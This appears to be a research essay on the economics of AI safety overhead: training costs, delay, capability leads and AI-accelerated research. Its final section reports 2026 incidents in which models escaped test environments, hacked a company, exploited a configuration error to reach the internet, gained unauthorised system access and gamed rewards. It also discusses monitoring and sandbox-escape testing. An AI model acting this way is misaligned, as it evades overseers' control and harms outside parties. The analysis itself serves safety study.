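These comparisons still assume that a weaker model loses no customers. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sales of $17 billion in the three months to September, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half the company kept about 66 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If that still held, losing 1% of sales would cost about $0.45 billion a year, nearly as much as one $0.5 billion training overhead. Losing 10% would cost about $4.5 billion,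 as much as nine such overheads. On these figures, even a small loss of customers could cost more than a year of extra training costs.

### Problems that stay solved and problems that return

The table treats the overhead as fixed, but how it changes from one model generation to the next depends on the safety problem. An essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism, distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from ongoing ones. Fire-resistant materials are an example of the first kind, since builders can use them in much larger buildings than anyone had planned. Computer security is ongoing, because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings.

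The essay draws a curve showing how investment in making a technology capable affects the total investment needed to keep it safe. For a once-and-done problem, the curve flattens after someone finds the solution. For an ongoing problem, it keeps climbing. Many real problems combine the two, with a burst of research followed by a small permanent expense. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of sending messages over noisy lines, but they make every message slightly longer.

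If the cost of safety follows a flat curve, it takes a smaller share of the budget as budgets grow. A fixed safety cost of $0.5 billion a year would have equaled 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing in 2024 and less than 6% of the amount Epoch projected for 2025. An overhead that is always half the cost of training stays the same size relative to training, however large budgets become. The claim about one-time costs fits the flat curve well, but developers don't yet know which curve AI safety will follow.

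The essay's author guessed that the height of the peak matters most. People could easily arrange to spend an extra 0.1% on safety, but spending a thousand times more would need very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to manage than a gradual one, and developers may not be able to pay for it in advance, because some safety work may be possible only once systems are capable enough to study. A developer with ample funds over a decade could still be short of money or time in the year it needed them.

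There are already signs of costs that appear as systems improve. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in its updated prospectus that it may "imminently" reach the threshold in its own safety policy for AI speeding up AI research. Crossing it would bring extra safety rules into force.

In Leike's example of using AI systems to do alignment research, a 1,000% tax raised the cost of that work from 1% to 11% of a new model's development budget. The example assumes a fixed amount of work for each generation. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he warns that the cost stays that low only if the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next, because otherwise the taxes compound. If the tax grew tenfold each time, the alignment work would cost 101% of the development budget for the next generation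 and 1,001% for the one after that.

This kind of compounding starts with weaker performance. The aligned system needs more computing power to do the research, which adds to the cost of developing its successor. A capability shortfall in one generation can therefore become a training overhead in the next, so it is risky for a developer to accept a weaker research system on the grounds that no customer will use it.

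Leike's other case is a single discovery that would align all later models. Here he thought the tax hardly mattered as long as people could raise enough money to make the discovery in time. Suppose the discovery would cost $2 billion before any tax, and people could raise $50 billion. They could afford a 1,000% tax, which would bring the cost to $22 billion, but not a 10,000% tax, which would bring it to $202 billion.

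A developer that made such a discovery might not keep the advantage. Denain and Wu point out that if most R&D spending goes on finding out what works, a follower that learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Their evidence is weak, since MiniMax fits the idea, having spent a larger share of its budget on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai doesn't. If safety methods spread the same way, the discoverer would pay for the research and its rivals would pay only to apply it. Leike wanted developers to share alignment research freely, so he would see this copying as a benefit.

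### Who can pay

A developer could try to recover the extra training cost from its customers. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compared 18 models and found that those that cost 1% more to train were priced about 0.43% higher on average. Du interprets this as developers passing on part of their training costs, which conflicts with the standard model of competition, in which training cost has no effect on prices. But models that cost more to train are usually better, and customers pay more for better models, so the figure is weak evidence that developers could recover an overhead that leaves quality unchanged. The statistical evidence is also weak (p = 0.05, or 0.07 with more cautious error estimates).

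More encouragingly for safety-minded developers, Du's data suggest that a developer that trains efficiently can afford a large percentage increase in training cost. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $340 million to train and DeepSeek-V3 $5.4 million, mainly because DeepSeek's design needed about a hundredth of the computation. Even if a method had made DeepSeek-V3 ten times as expensive to train, it would have cost less than a sixth as much as GPT-4.5. However, these figures cover only final runs, and the models were not equally capable.

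Money that customers don't provide has to come from investors, a parent company or a state. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of September and held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. Six overheads of $0.5 billion a year would use about 2% of that reserve. Mowshowitz observed that the company had spent very little of what it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive.

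About $94 billion of Anthropic's reported $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year came from an accounting rule, so the total is a misleading measure of how much investors are subsidizing the company. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, and it had to record the increase as a loss. The loss from running the business was $1.26 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. By then, Anthropic could pay its computing bill from sales instead of relying on investors.

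The reserve is less comfortable than it looks, because Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September, about as much as a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total was payable whether or not Anthropic used the computers. With fixed bills this large, losing sales is more dangerous than spending another few hundred million dollars on training.

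Some of the investors' money also returns to them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Such a supplier could support an expensive safety method by lowering its prices, or discourage one by raising them.

Investors can also change their minds. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that AI share prices had fallen worldwide, borrowing costs had risen, and some investors' valuations of Anthropic had dropped from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Even Meta, which funds its AI laboratory from its other businesses, was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

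Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the clearest examples of developers with wealthy parent companies, but their subsidies are harder to measure than Anthropic's losses. Epoch's median estimate of DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.58 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Google could therefore supply the chips for a large training overhead without outsiders noticing, or refuse a small one because another division wanted the chips.

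A government could pay the extra training cost from taxes and would not need customers. But the five developers that Epoch places at the frontier in computing power are all companies or divisions of companies, so a government that wanted to finance a safer frontier model would probably have to pay one of them or compete with them for chips.

### When money can't buy more chips

Anthropic writes in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve. It runs its computers as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. Extra training therefore takes computer time away from experiments or customers, in addition to the money spent on chips.

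In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 of revenue. If it moved $0.5 billion of computing from serving to training, and the lost work would have earned the average amount, it would give up about $3.4 billion in sales. A weaker model that needed 30% more computing power per answer could handle only 77% of the work on the same chips, which at the first-half rate would mean about $7.5 billion less in sales a year. Chip scarcity makes both extra training and weaker capability several times as expensive, and lowers the break-even point from about three new models a year to about two.

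The shortage also protects a developer whose model is slightly weaker. While demand exceeds supply, other customers are waiting to replace any who leave for a better rival, so a small shortfall in capability may not reduce sales.

A developer could instead fund the extra training by cutting its experiments. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, a 50% overhead on final runs would use up about 6% of the money for other R&D, and a tenfold training cost would use up all of it. The most a developer could fund this way would be roughly an eightfold cost at Z.ai and a little over fourfold at MiniMax, which spends more of its budget on final runs. A developer near its limit would finish its current model safely but have almost no money left for the experiments needed to build the next one. The next model would probably be weaker as a result.

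Buying more computing power at short notice is possible but expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion computing bill. Nolan reports that Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, and blamed this spending and $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic says that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than long-term contracts. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) adds that the company expects to use more of it in the near future. Some of the extra capacity comes from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which rents data centres to both Anthropic and Google. SpaceXAI could presumably charge more or stop renting them out if it needed the chips for its own models.

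Long-term contracts are cheaper but take longer to deliver capacity. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of the chips it has ordered won't arrive until 2028 or later. New data centres also need electricity and connections to the grid. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the US power grid, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. A developer that today adopts a method with twice the training cost can't count on having twice the chips for its next model, even if its backers are rich.

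The shortage may not last. Anthropic warns that its profit margins could shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Extra training would then run on chips the company had to pay for anyway, while a weaker model would bring in less money to pay for them.

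## What measurements of AI progress show about the cost of delay

If a developer can't get more chips, a safer training method that needs more computation will take longer. Some safety work also takes weeks no matter how much money the developer has. Rivals keep improving in the meantime, so a developer that accepted a higher training cost to keep its model strong could still end up with a weaker model than theirs. The size of the loss depends on how often the delay recurs, how fast AI is improving and how far ahead the developer was.

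### When extra training takes extra time

Suppose a training run takes 12 weeks and a safer method needs 50% more computing. On the same chips, the run takes 18 weeks. If the developer uses 50% more chips and can divide the work among them efficiently, the run still takes 12 weeks, so the safer method adds expense but no delay. If the method instead requires four weeks of human inspection after the run, the model is ready after 16 weeks however many chips the developer buys.

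More generally, let W be the weeks of computing that an ordinary method needs on the developer's current chips, and H the weeks of work that more chips can't shorten. A method that needs k times as much computing, run on m times as many chips, takes kW/m + H weeks. The developer can offset k by paying for more chips, but that doesn't reduce H.

When OpenAI aligned GPT-3, much of the work belonged to H. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists the steps, which had to be done in order. Staff collected prompts and example answers and fine-tuned the model on them. They then gathered people's judgements of which answers were better, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as rewards for reinforcement learning. Finally, people evaluated the result. Each step typically took several attempts and some debugging.

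By the time Leike wrote, reusing data and code had cut this process from about nine months to three. He expected trouble once models could do tasks whose results people struggle to judge, because developers would then need AI systems to help judge them, and the tools for that were unfinished. The drop therefore illustrates how quickly a developer can shorten a familiar process, but it is a poor guide to how long an unfamiliar one will take.

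A developer can sometimes save time by doing work in parallel instead of in sequence. If half of all training attempts pass an inspection for deception, a developer that trains one model at a time will need two attempts on average. If it instead trains four versions at once, it has a 94% chance that at least one passes after the time of a single run, but it pays for four runs instead of an expected two. The 94% assumes that the versions fail independently. If they share a flaw from the training method, all four will fail, and the developer will have to find the flaw before it can try again.

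A developer that postpones only a model's release loses sales, but its researchers can use the model in the meantime and start work on its successor. If the safety work has to come before anyone inside the company uses the model, the delay also slows research.

### How delays add up

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that pace, a week's delay amounts to about a quarter of a point and a month's delay to a little over one point.

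Suppose a developer and its rival have equally capable models, and each plans to finish a new one every 26 weeks. The developer then adopts a safety method that adds four weeks. If it needs the extra weeks only once, every later model is four weeks late and the gap stays at 1.1 points. If it needs them for every model, the sixth comes out in week 180 instead of week 156. It matches what the rival could do 24 weeks earlier, so it is 6.5 points behind.

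The table also includes a case where AI progress speeds up, with a pace that starts at 14 points a year and doubles every two years. As their own models improve, both developers speed up in the same way.

| Model | Extra weeks on first model only: weeks late | Points behind, steady pace | Points behind, rising pace | Extra weeks on every model: weeks late | Points behind, steady pace | Points behind, rising pace |
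|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Third | 4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 12 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Sixth | 4 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 24 | 6.5 | 19.8 |

When progress speeds up, a single four-week delay leaves a developer further behind its rival in points as time goes on. The developer goes through the same acceleration and stays only four weeks late, but the rival gains more points in those four weeks than it did before. In Kokotajlo's scenario of sudden self-improvement, a four-week lag could be decisive.

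Faster progress can also delay the developer by more weeks overall if safety work doesn't speed up with everything else. Suppose AI systems halve the time needed to build a model, from 26 weeks to 13, but people still need four weeks to inspect it. The inspection then adds 31% to the schedule instead of 15%, and the developer loses four weeks every quarter instead of every half-year.

All of this assumes that a developer can't start its next model until it has finished the last one, but large developers overlap their work. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If each model had needed four weeks of inspection by a separate team, each release would have slipped by four weeks without delaying the others. The delays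 would have added up only if each model depended on the one before, or if the same people or chips had to finish one job before starting the next.

A delay to one model is becoming more likely to delay the next, because developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones. This would happen if a developer didn't let its researchers use a model until it had passed inspection.

The arithmetic also ignores how cheaply followers can copy leaders, so repeated delays may cost somewhat less than the table suggests.

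### How long a lead lasts

How much the four-week delays matter depends on the size of a developer's lead. GPT-4 held the top place on Epoch's index for about a year, and no model since has held it for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. A developer with a seven-week lead could stay ahead after one four-week delay, but not after two.

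However, a model often loses the top place to its own successor. OpenAI led the index without interruption from April to November 2025, but with four different models. For a developer deciding how much delay to accept, the time another company took to match a model's score is a more useful measure than time at the top. Epoch's scores and release dates give a median of about 15 weeks for the twelve reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and April 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its lead over other companies for little more than two weeks, while no other company matched OpenAI's o3 for 31 weeks.

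On that measure, a typical leader could be delayed by four weeks three times and keep its lead, but would lose it with the fourth delay. A leader that released two models a year, each four weeks late, would reach that point after about two years.

These leads are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 with 162.5 points against 161.7. Epoch's 90% ranges for the two models are about 159 to 166 and 159 to 165, so it isn't clear that Claude Fable 5 is actually ahead. An error of three points in either direction is equivalent to about 11 weeks of progress, so the index can't be used to tell whether a developer is four weeks ahead.

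Leads over Chinese developers are longer. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Six four-week delays add up to about five and a half months, so an American leader would stay ahead of China at the average gap but fall behind at the smallest. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, scored 157.3. The best American models had passed that score between early February and early March, so Kimi K3 was four to five months behind, and it scored 5 points below the best public model at the time.

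More recent scores suggest progress may have sped up. The research and design group Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. That would be a gain of about 11 points in five months, roughly twice the earlier rate. But older scores can move by several points when Epoch adds tests and recalculates the whole index. Globaia's chart has GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's table has it at 126, so part of the gain could come from recalculation.

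The index also doesn't measure sales or power. Chinese models handled half of OpenRouter's tokens in October 2026 even though they trailed the best American models by months. A developer that fell 5 points behind might lose very few of the customers who want cheap translation but many of those who want the best help with programming. In a conflict between states, a 5-point gap might make no difference or might be decisive, and we can't tell which from data on past conflicts. The index covers mainly released models, so a developer that keeps its best system for its own researchers could be months ahead without appearing so.

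### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

How much a developer loses by delaying depends heavily on whether AI systems are speeding up AI research. Researchers call the extreme form of this recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any contribution of AI to its own development and others only for self-reinforcing growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by seven economists and two researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, therefore avoids it as a technical term. The paper instead examines how strongly better models lead to still better models, and whether the effect is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without outside help.

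According to a note on the paper that METR (2026) published in July, the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. An acceleration in AI progress could stop for lack of data, computing power or experiments, or because models became good only at research tasks. The researchers found no overwhelming evidence for any of these, and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They called their numerical estimates very loose.

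Anthropic has published more evidence than most developers. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes coding agents that write and edit whole files, where staff once copied short snippets from a chatbot. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research. If the extra code was as good as the old code, every model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

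A reader's comment on Kwa's note explains why eight times as much code need not mean much faster research. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and each piece of code needs a matching amount of the other work. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the other work, and so could use only twice as much code. If staff produce eight times as much, either the two kinds of work don't depend on each other so strictly or much of the new code is worth less than the old. The commenter leans towards the second explanation, and suggests that staff test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

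Cunningham and Shetty (2026) give a related reason for caution in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare AI agents to robots that pick the apples on the low branches and leave the high ones to people. If this comparison holds, agents could quickly make the easy improvements without changing how fast people make the hard ones. Progress would jump once and then return to roughly its earlier pace.

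METR has been checking Anthropic's statements about this throughout 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than twofold. The confidential version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*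 (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The most thorough evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and results of internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

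The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year after that, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and thought other causes had probably been important in late 2025.

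Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the limits that METR acknowledged. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

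The figure also depends on which models METR counts. When it added models from other companies, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and catching up, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump in the spring of 2026 and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration visible and raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times.

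Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and said it was hard to know by how much.

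The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Spending reflects how much the researchers use AI, but it is a poor measure of how much faster they work.

On balance, the evidence supports some real acceleration at Anthropic, and a doubling of the pace is a reasonable central guess for tasks that are easy to score. At 29 points a year, a four-week delay sets Anthropic back 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 at the old pace. Six such delays set it back 13 points instead of 7.

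The effect on Anthropic's lead depends on how fast its rivals are improving. If they still gain 14 points a year, a four-week delay shrinks the lead by only 1.1 points, which Anthropic could regain in another four weeks. If they have sped up as much as Anthropic has, the lead shrinks by 2.2 points and Anthropic regains none of them. METR examined only one company, so its results don't show which case is closer to the truth. A developer that is pulling away from its rivals can tolerate far more delay than one that is only keeping pace with them.

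Forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up its own progress. Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project put METR's estimate into their model of AI progress. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone is speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7. If that was a one-time jump and the speed-up now stays constant, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each improvement speeds up the next, the model predicts four to five years of progress in 2027, and possibly much more. Three writers for the publication Scheme, whom Globaia cites, argue that METR's data fit a one-time jump and this kind of loop equally well. They add that a single unusually large training run might explain the jump, in which case the real speed-up could be only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

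Better measurements may not settle this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### When safety work may need the most time

If progress keeps accelerating, a delay will set a developer back most when AI systems contribute most to research. Safety work may also be most demanding around then. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* that the investment needed to keep AI safe will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately more intelligent than people.

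Before then, he thinks, AI systems would have trouble causing an existential catastrophe. A system about as capable as a person would find it hard to build its own base of power or run a rival laboratory, given the computing power involved. It would also struggle to go unnoticed inside a company that was looking for it. Long after the peak, researchers (by then mostly AI systems) would have worked out how to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision.

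In between, AI may automate capabilities research much faster than safety research. Capabilities are easier to score, so it is easier to train systems to improve them. Recognising a safer research direction may take something closer to philosophical judgement. Before that period, people set the pace of automation, so no field can get too far ahead of another.

Cotton-Barratt was not very confident in this picture, and a reader, Will Aldred, questioned the last part. Aldred gave only a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligent system would be philosophically competent by default, and noted that OpenAI's o1 had improved much more in subjects with clear right answers than in writing. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety requires only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about factual questions that nobody can yet test. Developers could train for it on questions whose answers they already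 know. If Aldred is right and the weaker skill is also hard to train, the need for slow human judgement won't fall after the peak as Cotton-Barratt expects.

A developer that has to stop and inspect each model would face the longest inspections at the peak, when each week of delay would also set it back the most. Money saved in earlier years would help only with the parts of the work that chips can do. Leike also thought that time would matter more than lost performance when AI systems do alignment research. If that research fell behind, he argued, people would have to slow or pause AI development, which he considered a very difficult coordination problem. He recommended starting the research as early as possible.

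There is a little evidence on whether safety research is already falling behind. In one week of July 2026, safety research used 6% of Anthropic's R&D computing but 12% of the computing its AI systems used to do research themselves, according to figures that Globaia relays. The larger share in automated research is the opposite of what Cotton-Barratt feared. Both shares are probably too low, because Anthropic counted work that helped both safety and capabilities as capabilities. One week can't establish a trend, and no outsider has confirmed how Anthropic divided the work. METR had planned to examine the division, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached any conclusions.

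## Developers that paused, delayed or restricted their systems in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic chose to accept both extra training cost and weaker capability. They interrupted training for safety reasons, and they sold their strongest models in versions that refuse some requests. OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model it had planned to sell in October. Both companies explained these decisions publicly, and Anthropic's prospectus shows its revenue before and after some of them.

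### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI paused some of its training because its models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and because early tests suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

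Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued other research and work on customer products during the pause. The company still wrote that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Engineers had to move many jobs into more isolated computing environments before restarting them, and they prioritized safety and alignment work.

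Rebuilding these environments is mostly a one-time expense for OpenAI, but it will have to pay for monitoring with every model. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks, though the figure varies widely between jobs. If that activity uses half of a training run's computing power, monitoring adds about 10% to the run's computing cost.

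OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra, which adds to the serving cost. Its 20% estimate covers only research. If monitoring customers' use also added 20%, a developer that spends $5 billion a year on serving would pay another $1 billion a year, twice the $0.5 billion training overhead in the earlier example.

The table shows estimates of how much capability a developer could have lost from each interruption of known length, based on Epoch AI's pace of 14 points a year and METR's figure of 29 for Anthropic. It also compares each delay with the median lead of 15 weeks.

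| Interruption | Length | Loss at 14 points a year | Loss at 29 points a year | Share of a 15-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | 2 weeks | 0.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | 11 days | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Start of Anthropic's next pretraining run | 6 weeks or more | 1.6 or more | 3.3 or more | 40% or more |

These figures assume that all progress stopped, but some continued, so the actual effects of the interruptions were probably smaller than those in the table. The table leaves out the hold on OpenAI's largest run because the company's two posts give its end date but not its start date. If it began in late July, it lasted about a month.

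OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 chips to train it, in its largest training run so far. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development, so the slowdown lasted less than four weeks. It had not given a release date, so outsiders can't calculate how late the model was.

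Astra's success is weak evidence that the hold did OpenAI little harm, because the run OpenAI held back was for later versions of Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) relays the company's report that this version scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Agents' Last Exam test and cost much less per task. It might have come out some weeks earlier without the hold, but customers still had a better model within three months of the restart.

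### The pause in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models and running them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

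During those 11 days OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of the lost training time therefore went to security work that OpenAI would have needed to do anyway.

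Further interruptions are possible. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Two pauses within about two months are also hard to describe as a one-time expense.

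Customers had little reason to notice the September pause. OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) describes more than 20 announcements at the company's developer conference on 29 September and puts OpenAI's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure does not show whether the pauses affected the size of the business. OpenAI had presumably trained the September models before the pause, so any gap in releases would have appeared later. It released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November.

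OpenAI paused even though it was losing money. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses deepened in the second quarter, while Anthropic made a small operating profit. This fits the claim that a developer with generous investors can afford extra training costs, at least when the delay lasts only days or weeks.

### Anthropic's interrupted training

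Anthropic paused part of its reinforcement learning after some of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Models learn in environments, which are sets of scored practice tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused higher-risk environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but some environments still needed a manual review and others needed better software for detecting forbidden behaviour. Anthropic also suspended outside tests of these models' hacking abilities, and briefly suspended its own.

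A LessWrong post, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, suggests that pausing the training environments was plausibly much more expensive than pausing the tests. It also notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped completely.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system that manages them. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and returned those environments to use only after fixing them. During a separate security effort that began in April, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

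Some of this expense probably improved the models. The faults included broken tasks, from which a model learns little, and tasks that let it cheat. To test the faults' effects, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model would cause harm to complete its tasks, but Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A developer that finds such a problem only after training would have to repeat some of the work or sell a less trustworthy model, so checking the environments first may be cheaper.

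But the checking has to continue. Anthropic had been expanding its monitoring since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by the spring of 2026 its staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them. Part of the cost of safe training therefore grows with the amount of training.

### Revenue after the pauses

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026, when it froze its environments and moved engineers to security work. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue of $11.56 billion for that quarter and $16.29 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter. According to Mowshowitz, revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, when Anthropic paused its higher-risk training.

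Other factors explain the sales slowdown after the summer pause better than the pause itself does. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality and customers were impressed by Astra. He also mentions problems with data retention for Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and a possible seasonal dip in use. Third-quarter customers were mostly using models Anthropic had trained earlier, so an August pause could have affected few of those sales.

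Existing customers didn't leave in large numbers. The Indian Express reports that revenue from each of Anthropic's five largest customers reached a record in the third quarter. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. Weekly use of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also doubled on OpenRouter in early October.

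These figures are a poor test of what a pause costs. The pauses were few and short, and the quarterly revenue figures are unaudited. The market was also growing so fast that a company could lose customers to a rival and still report record sales.

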